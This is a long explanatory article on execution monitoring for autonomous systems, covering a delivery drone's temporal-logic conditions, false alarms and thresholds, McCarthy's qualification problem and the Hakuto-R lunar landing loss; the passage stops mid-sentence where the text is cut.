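# Execution Monitoring in Autonomous Systems: Why Failure Conditions Are Hard to Specify, and the Alternatives

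## What execution monitoring is

Execution monitoring means checking, while an autonomous system acts, whether its actions are going as they should. Autonomous systems such as warehouse robots, self-driving cars and drones choose their own actions without a person watching each step, so they need a component, called the monitor, to detect problems such as a slipping grip or a blocked route. The simplest monitor has a list of monitoring conditions, which are statements it can test against sensor readings, and raises an alarm when one of them is false.

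The example used here is a drone that picks up a box and delivers it, from Doherty, Kvarnström and Heintz (2009), *A temporal logic-based planning and execution monitoring framework for unmanned aircraft systems*. They worked with unmanned helicopters at Linköping University in Sweden and imagined them carrying food and medicine to injured people after a tsunami. To pick up a box, the drone hovers above it, lowers a device on a winch, attaches the device to the box and raises it again. It then flies to the destination and sets the box down. The group tested these deliveries in a simulator that ran the real flight-control software, because the winch and its electromagnet were still under development.

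### Plans and learned policies

A plan is a sequence of actions that a planning program works out in advance. Each action has preconditions, which must be true before it can start, and effects, which should be true once it has ended. For example, before attaching a box, the drone adjusts its position. The preconditions of this action are that the drone is near the box and carries no cargo, its effect is that the drone is ready to attach the box, and it may take at most five seconds. The planner searches for a sequence in which every action's preconditions hold when its turn comes and the goal has been achieved by the end. Even a small job, with four boxes, one drone and one carrier that holds several boxes, takes roughly 150 to 250 actions.

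A plan of this kind contains a prediction for every step. After the attaching action, the box should hang from the drone, and a monitor can check whether it does. The predictions rest on the assumptions that only the drone changes the world and that the planner started from accurate information. Doherty and colleagues point out that these assumptions are often untrue. Somebody may move the box, or it may weigh more than the planner's model allows for. An action can also fail to have its modelled effect, however much work went into the model. Fritz (2005), in *Execution Monitoring*, a survey of the early work, adds that the goal may change while the plan is running.

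Many newer robots run a policy instead of such a plan. A policy is a rule or trained network that chooses the next action from the current observations. According to *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026), the most impressive results have come from training deep neural networks to imitate human operators, who demonstrate tasks such as folding clothes or making coffee. The most capable of these policies are vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot actions. Many policies output a short sequence of actions, and the robot carries out the first few before it runs the network again.

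Such a policy does not output a description of how the world should look after an action. If a robot arm closes its gripper beside a cup instead of around it, the policy provides no expected effect, such as "the cup is in the gripper", for a monitor to compare with the camera image. The monitor's designer has to get that expectation from somewhere else.

Learned policies also have their own ways of failing. According to Agia, they remain highly sensitive to the shape and position of objects, lighting, the wording of the instruction and irrelevant details of the scene. Their errors also compound, because a slightly wrong movement puts the robot in a situation that its training covered less well, where its next movement is likely to be worse. The resulting failures are often undramatic. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026)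 classifies the failures of one such model, π0.5, on a set of simulated tasks. The robot got stuck or made no progress in 24.5% of the failures, displaced an object in 18.2%, and went for the wrong target in 13.6%. A monitor that looks at one moment at a time can miss a stuck robot, because standing still breaks no obvious rule at any single moment.

### Faults, discrepancies and failures

A fault is a defect in a part, such as a worn motor or a broken altimeter. A discrepancy is a difference between what was expected and what the sensors show. A failure is an execution that does not achieve its task or that breaks a safety requirement. Any of these can occur without the others. For example, a drone can still deliver its box with a broken altimeter if it has a working spare. It can also fail without any faults, because the wind has rolled the box into a ditch or because its policy was trained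 on pictures of brown boxes and does not recognize a white one.

Most discrepancies are harmless. If the planner predicted an altitude of 5 m and the drone measures 4.984 m, there is most likely no need to abort the mission, as Doherty and colleagues note. Fritz gives two reasons why real systems meet so many of these differences. Nobody can exactly predict continuous quantities such as height and speed, and much of what happens around a robot has nothing to do with its task. Leaving those details out of the model would not help, because some of them matter in other situations. A discrepancy can even be helpful, as when somebody has already carried the box half of the way. A monitor that merely compared prediction and observation would therefore raise many needless alarms. Monitoring conditions specify which differences count.

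Much of the drone's monitoring relies on two conditions. The first is a safety condition, which must stay true over a stretch of time. Once the drone has attached the box, the box must stay attached until the drone reaches its destination, and the condition is violated as soon as the box comes off early. The second is a progress condition, which must become true before a deadline. After take-off, the drone must gain enough height within a set time, which it will fail to do if its load is too heavy. This violation can be detected only when the deadline passes, so a generous deadline delays the alarm, while a tight one sets off an alarm for every drone that climbs slowly into a headwind. Doherty and colleagues write both kinds of condition in a temporal logic, a formal language for statements about how things change over time.

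### Detection, diagnosis and recovery

Suppose the load on the drone's cable suddenly reads zero. Detection is noticing this and raising an alarm. Diagnosis is finding the cause. The magnet may have lost power, the box may have torn, or the load sensor may have broken. The cause matters because if the sensor broke, the box still hangs from the cable and the drone should perhaps fly on. Recovery is whatever the system then does to complete the task or limit the harm.

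In the Linköping system, the drone first cancels its plan, brakes if necessary, and hovers. It may then run a short routine specific to the violated condition. After a failed take-off, for example, the routine can lower the drone's estimate of how many boxes it can lift. The drone then gathers what information it can about its surroundings, and the planner produces a new plan. If the same problem keeps recurring, the routine can drop some of the goals or call a human. This scheme depends on some favourable circumstances. A helicopter can hover while the planner works, but a fixed-wing aircraft has to circle. The simulator also provided the exact location of a dropped box. A real drone would have to search for it, which the group had not yet tried.

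Definitions differ in how much of this they include. Fritz counts replanning as part of execution monitoring and puts a separate step before replanning, state evaluation, which checks whether the current plan still works from the system's current state. Agia gives the monitor a smaller task. At each moment, it must use the states and actions so far to output "ok" or "failure", according to whether the policy will fail if it continues. It does not have to identify the cause or choose a remedy. This smaller task is easier to measure because one can check whether an alarm was correct without also judging the response to it.

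Control engineers have long studied the same problem as fault detection and isolation, where isolation means working out which part is defective. A common method calculates from a mathematical model what a sensor should read, subtracts the actual reading, and declares a fault when the difference passes a threshold. According to Pettersson's 2005 survey, roboticists met the problem in planning, when they needed their robots to notice that a plan had stopped working. His thesis, *Model-free execution monitoring in behavior-based mobile robotics*, describes a monitor as a system that lets a robot detect and classify failures when execution does not go as planned. The different starting points matter because a delivery can fail without any part breaking, so a list of parts that can break, which is enough to describe the faults of a gearbox, would miss some of a robot's failures.

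### False alarms, misses and delay

A false alarm is an alarm during an execution that would have succeeded. A miss is a failure for which the monitor raises no alarm, or none in time. Detection delay is the time between the onset of the failure and the alarm. If the drone drops its box just after take-off and the monitor checks for the box only on arrival, the delay is almost the whole flight.

Whether an alarm comes "in time" depends on the definition used. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* counts an alarm as a detection if it comes before the end of the rollout (one recorded attempt at a task), and as an early detection only if it comes no later than the moment of failure. Measuring delay requires someone to mark when each failure began. *FailureSpot* (2026) reports that its detector, at its most accurate setting, raised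 its alarms before the average onset of failure. This is encouraging, but a comparison with an average doesn't show how many alarms came before the failures they flagged.

Many monitors for learned policies work with a score and a threshold. In the notation of *Progress Probes $P^2$* (2026), the monitor computes at each time $t$ a number $s(\tau_t)$ from the observations and actions so far, and the number is higher the less the attempt resembles a successful one. The alarm comes at

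$$T_\delta = \inf\{t \mid s(\tau_t) > \delta\},$$

the first moment at which the score exceeds the threshold $\delta$. If that never happens, $T_\delta$ is infinite and the monitor stays silent. It follows that, on any given attempt, a higher threshold can only make the alarm later or remove it.

The table shows how the counts change with the threshold. It uses invented figures for 100 deliveries by the drone, of which 20 fail and 80 succeed. Scores range from 0 to 1.

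| Threshold | Failures caught | Misses | False alarms | Successes without an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 19 | 1 | 24 | 56 |
| 0.5 | 16 | 4 | 8 | 72 |
| 0.7 | 10 | 10 | 1 | 79 |

At a threshold of 0.3, the monitor misses almost no failures, but more than half of its alarms are false. Raising the threshold to 0.7 makes nearly every alarm correct, but the monitor then misses half of the failures. The right choice depends on how bad it is to lose a box compared with interrupting a flight.

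*Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) tests monitors on a physical robot. On a task with two cups, the best monitor caught 8 of 14 failures and raised one false alarm among 8 successes. The total doesn't show how much its performance varied by stage, since it caught all six failures at the second cup but none of the four at the first.

Detecting failures sooner can also mean more false alarms. The drone's sensor readings travel through a distributed system, and some arrive late. Doherty and colleagues let the monitor wait some milliseconds for late readings before it tests a condition. This avoids alarms caused by incomplete data, but delays every genuine alarm by the same amount. They also worry that a persistent false alarm could stall the system entirely by making it keep recovering from a failure that never happened, a problem specific to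 autonomous machines.

Researchers often summarize a monitor's performance with one number, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). The curve plots the share of failures caught against the share of successes that trigger a false alarm, at every possible threshold. The area equals the chance that a randomly chosen failure has a higher score than a randomly chosen success, so 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

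The cup monitor had an AUROC of 0.70, with an interval from 0.49 to 0.90, so there were too few attempts to rule out guessing. A high AUROC can also be misleading. *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (2026) notes that in many simulated tests, a successful attempt stops as soon as the task is done, while a failed one runs until the time limit. In one such test, successes took a median of 13 rounds of consulting the policy and failures took 28, and the number of rounds alone predicted failure with an AUROC of 1.000. That number is useless during execution, because every attempt still running at the tenth round has the same count. The paper's remedy is to compare only attempts that are still running at the same moment.

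### Explicit and implicit specifications

A monitor that uses thresholds or counts still needs a standard of correctness. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, a survey by Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026), divides monitors for robot policies by where that standard comes from. Some use explicit specifications, which are logical statements of what must hold. Others use implicit ones, such as collections of states that people have labelled as known failures, unusual behaviour in situations far from the training data, and the verdicts of large vision-language models, which answer questions about images.

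The drone's two conditions are explicit, so anyone can read them and object that the deadline is too short. A network that has seen hundreds of good deliveries and raises an alarm when a new one looks different applies an implicit standard, and nobody can read off what it forbids. Manganaris and colleagues find that explicit monitors suit many kinds of system but are less specialised for the errors of robot policies, while researchers have already run implicit monitors on real robots with one and two arms. They say that applying more general and precise notions of correctness to such robots remains future work. The two kinds of monitor can overlap, since a threshold on a learned score is an explicit rule even though nobody can interpret the score.

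There are five main views on where the conditions should come from. Engineers can write them by hand in a formal language, or derive them from the plan or a model of the system. They can train a monitor on examples of normal execution. They can use a general-purpose model to look at the scene and judge whether something has gone wrong. Or they can monitor only a few safety limits and switch to a simple, trusted fallback behaviour after an alarm. Supporters of these views disagree about whether a monitor can catch failures that nobody foresaw, and about whether its alarms are worth acting on. The disagreement starts from the difficulty of covering every possible failure. The drone's two conditions cover a dropped box and a failed climb, but a delivery can go wrong in many other ways.

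## Why the conditions are hard to write

Somebody has to decide which differences between the plan's predictions and the sensor readings should raise an alarm. A monitor that raised an alarm at every difference would need no list of failures, because any failure the sensors can register would eventually show up as a difference, but it would also raise needless alarms throughout a normal flight.

### Most differences are harmless

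An obvious fix for the drone that measures 4.984 m instead of 5 m is to have the monitor ignore differences below a tolerance of, say, 10 cm. This handles small errors in measurement and control, but the size of a difference is a poor guide to its importance. The drone may fly 2 m too high over open ground without affecting the delivery, whereas an error of 10 cm while it lowers its magnet can keep the magnet from touching the box.

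Doherty and colleagues add two reasons against checking every prediction. First, some facts are difficult to sense or take a lot of resources to sense. For instance, a drone might have to fly back to the depot to confirm that the remaining boxes are still there. Second, a richer planning model makes more predictions, and many of the extra ones are irrelevant to whether the plan works, so a better model would make this kind of monitor worse. They conclude that a human is best placed to decide which predictions matter and whether each is worth the resources needed to check it.

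Limiting the model to what matters works for the artificial problems in the planning literature, where, as Fritz notes, virtually any difference affects the plan. It does not work for a real delivery, where a van parked beside the drop-off point makes no difference until the wind forces the drone to approach from that side. The model has to include the van, and the system has to determine each time whether it matters. In 2005, Fritz found that researchers had paid very little attention to this decision and had never treated it formally.

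This argument rules out simply comparing prediction with observation, but the choice of which differences matter could still be automated. Fritz describes an early framework that does this by simulating the rest of the robot's program from the new situation. If the simulation succeeds, the framework treats the difference as irrelevant. But the simulation accounts only for what the model contains, so it will predict success for a delivery that is about to fail for a reason outside the model.

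### Preconditions without end

John McCarthy argued in *Epistemological Problems of Artificial Intelligence* (1977) that there is always another reason an action might fail. McCarthy, a computer scientist at Stanford, wanted programs to decide what to do by reasoning logically from common-sense facts, and he asked what a program would have to know to use a boat. A simple rule is that if things enter a boat, the boat travels to another point on the shore, and the things get out, then they are at that other point. The rule is false for a rowboat that leaks or has no oars. One can add those exceptions, but a critic can always think of another, such as McCarthy's example of a diesel boat whose exhaust stack takes a direct hit from a cow turd dropped by a passing hawk.

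McCarthy called this the qualification problem. The qualifications of an action are all the conditions that must hold for it to have its intended effect. His later paper *Circumscription* returns to the rowboat. Its oars and rowlocks (the brackets that hold the oars) must be present and unbroken, and they must fit each other. Each added requirement makes the rule harder to apply, and people can still think of requirements that it omits. The drone's attaching action has the same problem. The drone must be near the box and carry no cargo, but the magnet must also have power, the top of the box must be free of ice, and the box must not be tied to the ground.

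McCarthy's proposed solution was to replace the exceptions with a single one: the action works unless something prevents it. He wrote this out for a robot that moves block $x$ onto block $y$ in a situation $s$:

$$\forall x\,y\,s.\ \bigl[\forall z.\ \neg\,\mathit{prevents}(z,\mathit{move}(x,y),s)\bigr] \rightarrow \mathit{on}(x,y,\mathit{result}(\mathit{move}(x,y),s))$$

In words, if no $z$ prevents the move, then $x$ is on $y$ afterwards. Separate sentences list the known obstacles, such as another object covering one of the blocks, and a programmer can add more without changing the rule.

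The program still has to get from "I know of no obstacle" to "there is no obstacle". McCarthy's method for this step, circumscription, is the assumption that the only obstacles are those that the known facts require. Let $P(x)$ mean that $x$ is an obstacle, and let $A(P)$ stand for the known facts about obstacles. For any candidate description $\Phi$, circumscription allows the program to assume

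$$A(\Phi) \land \forall x\,(\Phi(x) \rightarrow P(x)) \;\rightarrow\; \forall x\,(P(x) \rightarrow \Phi(x)).$$

If $\Phi$ fits all the facts and covers only obstacles, then $\Phi$ covers every obstacle. If the only obstacle in the facts is ice on the box, $\Phi$ can be "is that ice", and the program concludes that there are no other obstacles. If the facts include no obstacles, $\Phi$ can be a description that fits nothing, and the program concludes that there are none.

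The conclusion is a guess that a new fact can overturn. Circumscription differs in this way from ordinary deduction, in which an additional fact never removes a conclusion. McCarthy also considered using probabilities instead, but thought they would not work. People assume that the boat is normal before it occurs to them that a sea monster might swallow it, so they have usually not listed the possibilities to which they would assign probabilities.

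Circumscription helps a planner more than it helps a monitor. It lets the planner assume that nothing prevents an action, without a complete list of obstacles. The monitor has to detect when that assumption is wrong, and no sensor can test the statement "something prevents it".

The argument is weaker against a monitor that checks effects. After the attaching action and the lift, the drone's cable should carry a load. A single load reading can reveal a failed pickup, whether the cause is a dead magnet, ice on the box, or something nobody has thought of. However, the alarm comes only after the action has failed, which is acceptable for a missed pickup but less so for a boat that sinks in the middle of the river. The monitor also checks only the effects on its list. An action can cause damage unrelated to its purpose, such as blowing over a tent with the rotor's downdraught, and the list of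 possible side effects is as endless as the list of obstacles.

### The monitor tests readings

A monitor has to check even a well-chosen condition using sensor readings, which can be wrong. Peters and Parnas (2002) explain in *Requirements-based Monitors for Real-Time Systems* that a requirement concerns real quantities, such as the position of a pen, but the monitor receives only a device's readings of them. Many real situations can produce the same reading, and some may satisfy the requirement while others violate it.

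The set $W(s)$ contains every situation that could have produced the reading $s$. Peters and Parnas define two extreme monitors. A pessimistic monitor accepts the reading only if every situation in $W(s)$ satisfies the requirement. An optimistic monitor accepts it if at least one does.

One example is a robot arm from an undergraduate course at McMaster University in Canada. The arm traces a path through a maze with a pen and must keep the pen at least a set distance from the walls. A tablet under the maze could locate the pen to within 2 mm. Suppose the required distance is 3 mm (an invented figure) and the tablet shows the pen 4 mm from a wall. The true distance is then between 2 and 6 mm, so the pen may or may not be too close.

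| Distance shown by the tablet | Pessimistic monitor | Optimistic monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 1 mm | Alarm | Alarm |
| Between 1 and 5 mm | Alarm | No alarm |
| More than 5 mm | No alarm | No alarm |

The pessimistic monitor never misses a violation, but it accepts only readings from a strip 2 mm wide in the middle of the corridor, so it often raises an alarm when the pen is in a permitted place. The optimistic monitor raises no false alarms, but it can miss a pen that is touching the wall, because the tablet may show the pen 2 mm away. If the tablet's error were more than 3 mm, the pessimistic monitor would reject every position in the corridor. Peters and Parnas call such a monitor infeasible.

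Measurements of time have the same weakness. Suppose a monitor takes a reading every 100 ms, and one reading shows that somebody has pressed the stop button and the next shows that the arm has stopped. The readings show only that the delay was less than 200 ms. If the requirement allows 150 ms, a pessimistic monitor must raise an alarm no matter how quickly the arm stopped.

These results hold for every monitor that relies on sensors, including a trained one, but they do not establish how frequent the errors must be. A tablet accurate to 0.1 mm would make the doubtful zone very small. For any given sensor, the designer can only choose which error to risk, and Peters and Parnas consider the optimistic monitor unsuitable for safety-critical systems because it can miss failures. That preference assumes a false alarm does less harm than a miss, which depends on what the system does after the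 alarm.

### Thresholds depend on the situation

Some requirements, such as "the drone must eventually deliver the box", contain no number, and a monitor cannot use them until somebody supplies one. Peters and Parnas point out that no monitor can detect a violation of such a requirement, because the drone might still deliver the box. They recommend replacing it with a time limit. The right limit depends on the distance, the wind and how urgently the recipient needs the medicine.

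The Linköping drone's conditions need numbers to define even everyday words such as "moving". One condition is that the winch must not be down while the drone is moving. A hovering helicopter is never perfectly still, and noise makes its measured speed fluctuate, so Doherty and colleagues count the drone as moving only above a minimum speed. Gusts push the helicopter about, so a minimum set for calm air could produce false alarms on a windy day.

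The permitted value can also depend on what happened earlier. Doherty and colleagues describe a drone that may exceed its continuous power limit by a certain factor for a short time, if a long enough period of normal use follows. A reading of 120% of the limit is then allowed only for the first few seconds. The monitor can handle this because its own readings contain the relevant history.

A failure condition is harder to write when the permitted value depends on what the objects are. *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety* (Tsai, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), a position paper from the University of California, Berkeley, describes experiments in which a safety filter restricted a robot arm's movements differently depending on whether it held a dry sponge or a cup of water. The arm may turn a sponge upside down above a laptop but has to keep a cup of water level. No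 single limit on tilt suits both, because a limit strict enough for the water would raise an alarm for most movements of the sponge.

A designer can respond by writing cases, with one limit for open containers of liquid and another for everything else. This works as long as the designer thinks of the relevant cases and the robot recognises which one it is in. Tsai and colleagues cite a test of the second requirement using CORE, a system that works out rules from camera images and then keeps a robot out of the areas they forbid. In 30 trials with a four-legged robot, the remaining failures came from misreading the situation or misplacing the boundary, not from failing to enforce a correct one. Thirty trials are too few to estimate a failure rate, but they suggest that writing cases moves much of the difficulty from setting the limit to recognising the case. The list of cases is also as open-ended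 as McCarthy's list of qualifications.

### The Hakuto-R landing

In April 2023, the Japanese company ispace lost its lunar lander, Hakuto-R Mission 1, most likely because a monitoring condition had an unsuitable limit. ispace (2023) published its analysis of the flight data a month later.

The lander began its descent at 00:40 Japan time on 26 April, about 100 km above the Moon. Its computer estimated altitude using an inertial measurement unit, which senses acceleration and rotation, while a laser rangefinder measured the distance to the ground. SpaceNews, which covered ispace's briefing, reports that the two altitudes agreed until the lander crossed the rim of Atlas Crater, where it was due to land. The ground inside the rim is about 3 km lower, so the rangefinder's reading rose sharply. It then differed from the estimated altitude by more than the software allowed, so the software classified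 the reading as a sensor fault and blocked the rangefinder's data from then on.

At about 1:43, the scheduled landing time, the lander was upright and descending at less than 1 m/s, as planned. Its estimated altitude was zero, but its true altitude was about 5 km. The crater rim accounts for 3 km of that error, and ispace's report does not explain the rest. At that speed, the remaining descent would have taken more than 80 minutes. The lander kept descending slowly until it ran out of fuel, then fell. It hit the surface at more than 100 m/s, according to SpaceNews.

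The condition had roughly this form, where $\delta$ is the largest difference that the software tolerated:

$$|h_{\text{measured}} - h_{\text{estimated}}| \le \delta$$

A violation led the software to ignore the sensor. The rule was reasonable. Nobody can repair a rangefinder on its way to the Moon, and a landing computer that acts on a very wrong altitude may brake much too early or too late. The lander's motion also cannot change its altitude by 3 km in an instant. Ryo Ujiie, ispace's chief technology officer, told reporters that the company had included the rule to protect the lander if the sensor failed.

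According to ispace (2025), the company lost its second lander in June 2025 because of a hardware problem in the rangefinder. Valid measurements came too late for the lander to slow down enough. The rule from the first mission would not have prevented this, since it protects only against wrong readings. But the second loss does show that ispace had good reason to plan for a faulty rangefinder.

The rule's mistake was an assumption about the terrain. A lander's altitude above the ground is

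$$h = z - g,$$

where $z$ is its height above some fixed level and $g$ is the height of the ground beneath it, measured from the same level. The lander's motion changes $z$ smoothly. A sudden jump in the measured altitude therefore means either that the sensor is wrong or that $g$ has changed abruptly. The rule allowed only for the sensor. It assumed that the ground along the route had no step larger than $\delta$ that the estimate did not already include.

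This assumption was sensible for the original route. ispace had planned to land in Lacus Somniorum, a plain with few craters, but changed the site after the mission's critical design review in February 2021. Mehta reports in *Moon Monday #129*, a newsletter on lunar exploration, that the company chose the final site only a month before the launch in December 2022, and that its extensive simulations had been for the plain. ispace concluded that the simulations did not adequately include the terrain on the new route. The rule became wrong because nobody updated the limit when the landing site changed.

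The incident also shows that pessimistic monitors are not always safer. The lander rejected a correct reading because it seemed suspicious, and continued with a wrong estimate instead. This response to a false alarm most likely destroyed the lander.

### Tasks without an agreed standard

People who ask a robot to tidy the living room may not agree on what they want, whereas everybody involved in the lunar landing agreed on what success would be. Suppose a half-finished jigsaw puzzle lies on the floor. One resident wants the robot to put it back in its box, but another has spent three evenings on it and wants it left alone. A monitor could track the position of every piece and still be unable to test whether the room is tidy, because the residents have not agreed on what "tidy" means.

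Narrowing the task can often avoid this problem. "Put all the toys in the blue box" is easy to check, and a robot can ask about the jigsaw. But someone then has to foresee each doubtful point or answer a question about it, and the narrower task may leave out part of what the residents wanted.

Safety requirements are usually less controversial. Tsai and colleagues focus on physical harm to people, animals, property and the robot itself, which they want a household robot to avoid even when it cannot complete its task. For example, their imaginary robot, Tony, must not spill a hot drink on anyone. But they describe three ways protection can fail even when the requirement is clear.

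One difficulty is that the robot may enforce the wrong constraint. Suppose Tony, a household robot, is asked to move a desk lamp whose cord has looped around the handle of a glass pitcher near the edge of the table. Tony's arm stays well clear of the pitcher, which satisfies a condition against collisions, but the cord drags the pitcher off the table. The condition covered only contact between the arm and the pitcher, but the residents wanted the pitcher not to break. If Tony cannot see whether the cord passes through the handle, it should look from another angle or ask before lifting the lamp.

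The robot may also apply a correct constraint to stale evidence. Tony wipes up some paint with a dark cloth and is interrupted before it finishes rinsing the cloth. Later, somebody asks it to wipe a light-coloured chair. "Use only a clean cloth" is the right condition, but the folded cloth looks clean, and Tony's task record may list the cleaning as done. Tsai and colleagues argue that the restriction should stay in force until a new observation, a valid confirmation or a trusted physical model shows that the cloth is clean. They note that SafeManip, a system with a similar rule for contaminated tools, gets the tool's state from a simulator, but a real kitchen has no such record.

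Finally, the robot may detect the danger too late to act safely, or its safe fallback, such as stopping, may not work with the load it is carrying. For example, a robot that abandons its task while holding a full container still has to put the container down. The condition must therefore trigger early enough for the robot to do this, and how early depends on the load and the surroundings.

These scenarios are thought experiments, so they show that such failures are possible but not how often they happen. Tsai and colleagues suggest tests for them. For the lamp, a tester would keep the request and the positions of the lamp and pitcher the same, and change only whether the cord can pull the pitcher. A collision check on the arm would return the same result both times and fail the test. For the cloth, the tester would use washable paint and vary whether Tony had verified the cleaning, stopped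 partway or only recorded it as complete.

Only the lamp failure is strictly a problem of writing the condition, since the other two can happen even when the condition is correct. Tsai and colleagues assume throughout that somebody has specified the safety requirement, so their paper supports the claim that a clear requirement is hard to turn into reliable checks. The stronger claim, that some tasks have no clear requirement, depends on cases like the jigsaw.

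### Hard in practice and hard in principle

Hindsight helps distinguish the difficulty of writing one condition from the difficulty of listing them all. After the lunar landing failed, engineers could say that the rule had not allowed for a possible 3 km drop in the ground at the crater rim. Once somebody has mentioned the ice on the box or the cord around the pitcher, the result is clearly a failure, and a designer can write a condition against it if the robot has a sensor that can detect it. The practical difficulty is the number of conditions. More simulations, better sensors and more incident reports all help, but if McCarthy is right, none of them can show that the list is complete.

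The jigsaw is different because hindsight does not help. After the robot has put the puzzle away, everybody knows exactly what it did, but the residents still disagree about whether it made a mistake. The condition is hard to write in principle because someone must first decide what the robot should do. A resident can make that decision, or a manufacturer can make it for them, but an engineer cannot find it by studying the robot, the room, sensor data or incident reports.

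A method that detects trouble without a list of conditions could therefore help with the first difficulty while hiding the second. Suppose a company trains a monitor on recordings of people who always put jigsaws back in their boxes when they tidy a room. The monitor may then raise an alarm when a robot leaves a jigsaw on the floor, although nobody decided that this was wrong.

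## Writing the conditions by hand in a formal language

The most direct way to get monitoring conditions is to have someone who knows the task write them. An engineer decides that the box must not fall off in flight and writes this requirement as a formula, which a program tests against the drone's readings. The list of formulas will not be complete. The case for writing it anyway is that people can judge what belongs on it and others can check what they wrote.

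Doherty and colleagues chose this approach for their delivery drone because deciding which predictions are worth checking "is best done by a human". The planner's model does not mark losing the box as more important than a small error in altitude, but the engineer knows that the delivery fails if the drone loses the box.

Other people can also check a written condition for mistakes. One of the group's sample conditions is that no drone may fly higher than 50 m. An inspector who has never seen the control software can read this, ask where the limit comes from, and compare it with the regulations. A tester can run the condition on a recording of a flight at 60 m and confirm that it raises an alarm. During a mission, an alarm shows which requirement the drone has broken.

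Schirmer (2025), in *Specifying Monitors for Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems*, also argues that a programming error in the monitor is unlikely when a tool generates it automatically from the formula. Researchers have proved the translation correct, so the monitor checks exactly what the formula states. Its verdict can still be wrong if a sensor is wrong or if the engineer wrote the wrong formula.

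### Always, eventually and until

Most useful conditions concern more than a single moment. For example, "the box is attached" is false before the pickup and after the delivery, even when nothing is wrong. The condition has to specify when the box should be attached, and temporal logic has operators for this. Suppose $t$ is the current time, and $a$ and $b$ are numbers of milliseconds.

- $\Box_{[a,b]}\,\varphi$ ("always") means that $\varphi$ holds in every state from $t+a$ to $t+b$.
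- $\Diamond_{[a,b]}\,\varphi$ ("eventually") means that $\varphi$ holds in at least one state from $t+a$ to $t+b$.
- $\varphi \;\mathsf{U}_{[a,b]}\; \psi$ ("until") means that $\psi$ holds in some state from $t+a$ to $t+b$, and that $\varphi$ holds in every state from now until then.

An operator without an interval has no time limit. The altitude limit is therefore $\Box\,(\mathit{altitude} \le 50)$.

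Engineers can nest the operators. When the drone tries to pick up a box, its electromagnet may touch the box for an instant and lose it again. The condition $\Diamond_{[0,5000]}\,\mathit{attached}$ would count that instant as a success. Doherty and colleagues suggest

$$\Diamond_{[0,5000]}\,\Box_{[0,1000]}\,\mathit{attached},$$

which requires that, within five seconds, a period begins in which the box stays attached for at least one second.

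The same operators can express the drone's two main conditions, on keeping the box and on climbing after take-off. The group's first attempt at the box condition uses altitude to work out what the drone is doing. It assumes that drones fly well above 7 m and always descend below 4 m to attach or detach a box:

$$\Box\,\bigl(\mathit{attached} \land \mathit{altitude} \ge 7 \;\rightarrow\; (\mathit{attached}\;\mathsf{U}\;\mathit{altitude} \le 4)\bigr)$$

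This formula misses some failures, even though it looks right. If the drone drops the box at 5 m on its way up, the monitor raises no alarm, because the requirement applies only once the drone reaches 7 m. If the drone dips below 4 m for a reason other than releasing the box, the monitor stops checking the box until the drone climbs back to 7 m. Moving the two altitudes closer together would shrink the unmonitored gap but make a false alarm during a normal release more likely.

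The group's solution is to let conditions refer to the drone's own actions. The system keeps a flag for each action, which is true while the drone is carrying out that action. The improved condition belongs to the attaching action, and the monitor starts to check it when that action begins:

$$\mathit{attaching}\;\mathsf{U}_{[0,5000]}\;(\mathit{attached}\;\mathsf{U}\;\mathit{detaching})$$

The box must be attached within five seconds of the start of the pickup and stay attached until the drone deliberately begins to detach it. This condition covers the whole flight at any altitude. It also saves work, because the monitor checks only the drone and the box involved, and only after a pickup has begun.

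For the climb, the group writes $\mathit{climbing}\;\mathsf{U}\;(\mathit{altitude} \ge 7)$, which means the climbing action must not end before the drone has reached 7 m. This catches a drone that stops climbing too early. It doesn't catch a drone that is too heavy and runs the climbing action forever, because whenever the monitor checks, the action is still running and, as far as the monitor can tell, the drone could still reach 7 m. Adding a deadline solves this problem. With an invented limit of 20 seconds, the condition becomes $\Diamond_{[0,20000]}\,(\mathit{altitude} \ge 7)$.

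### Checking a formula as readings arrive

Doherty and colleagues use formula progression to check formulas during the flight. For each new state, the monitor evaluates the parts of the formula that concern the present and rewrites the rest as a requirement on the future. It can then discard the state. A monitor could instead store the whole flight and test every formula on the complete recording after each new reading, but this would take longer as the flight went on.

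Let $P(\varphi)$ be what remains of $\varphi$ after the current state, and let $n$ be the time between states. For a simple statement such as "the box is attached", $P$ is just true or false. For the operators, in slightly simplified form, the rules are:

$$
\begin{aligned}
P(\Box\,\varphi) &= P(\varphi) \land \Box\,\varphi\\
P(\Diamond_{[0,b]}\,\varphi) &= P(\varphi) \lor \Diamond_{[0,b-n]}\,\varphi\\
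P(\varphi\;\mathsf{U}\;\psi) &= P(\psi) \lor \bigl(P(\varphi) \land (\varphi\;\mathsf{U}\;\psi)\bigr)
\end{aligned}
$$

For instance, the rule for "eventually" requires $\varphi$ to come true either now or in the time left. When $b-n$ falls below zero, no time is left, so the part of the formula covering later times is false.

A simpler version of the box condition, with one reading per second, is $\Diamond_{[0,3]}(A\;\mathsf{U}\;D)$, where $A$ means that the box is attached and $D$ means that the drone is detaching it. Within three seconds, the box must be attached and then stay attached until the drone detaches it.

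| Time | Attached? | Detaching? | Remaining formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | No | No | $\Diamond_{[0,2]}(A\;\mathsf{U}\;D)$ | Two seconds are left from the next reading |
| 1 s | No | No | $\Diamond_{[0,1]}(A\;\mathsf{U}\;D)$ | One second is left from the next reading |
| 2 s | Yes | No | $(A\;\mathsf{U}\;D) \lor \Diamond_{[0,0]}(A\;\mathsf{U}\;D)$ | The box must stay on from now, or be on at the next reading and stay on |
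| 3 s | Yes | No | $A\;\mathsf{U}\;D$ | The deadline has passed, so the box must stay on |
| 4 s | No | No | False | Alarm |

At 4 s, the box is gone and the drone is not detaching it. Both halves of the rule for "until" are false, so the formula is false, and no later reading could change that. If the drone had started to detach the box at 4 s, the formula would have become true and the monitor could have stopped checking it.

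The remaining formula contains all the information about the past that the monitor needs, so at 3 s the monitor no longer keeps a record of when the magnet caught the box.

In this example, a single wrong reading from the load sensor would also have caused an alarm. Besides filtering the readings, Doherty and colleagues recommend writing conditions that tolerate some noise. The speed limit $\Box\,(\mathit{speed} \le T)$ raises an alarm after one bad reading. The version

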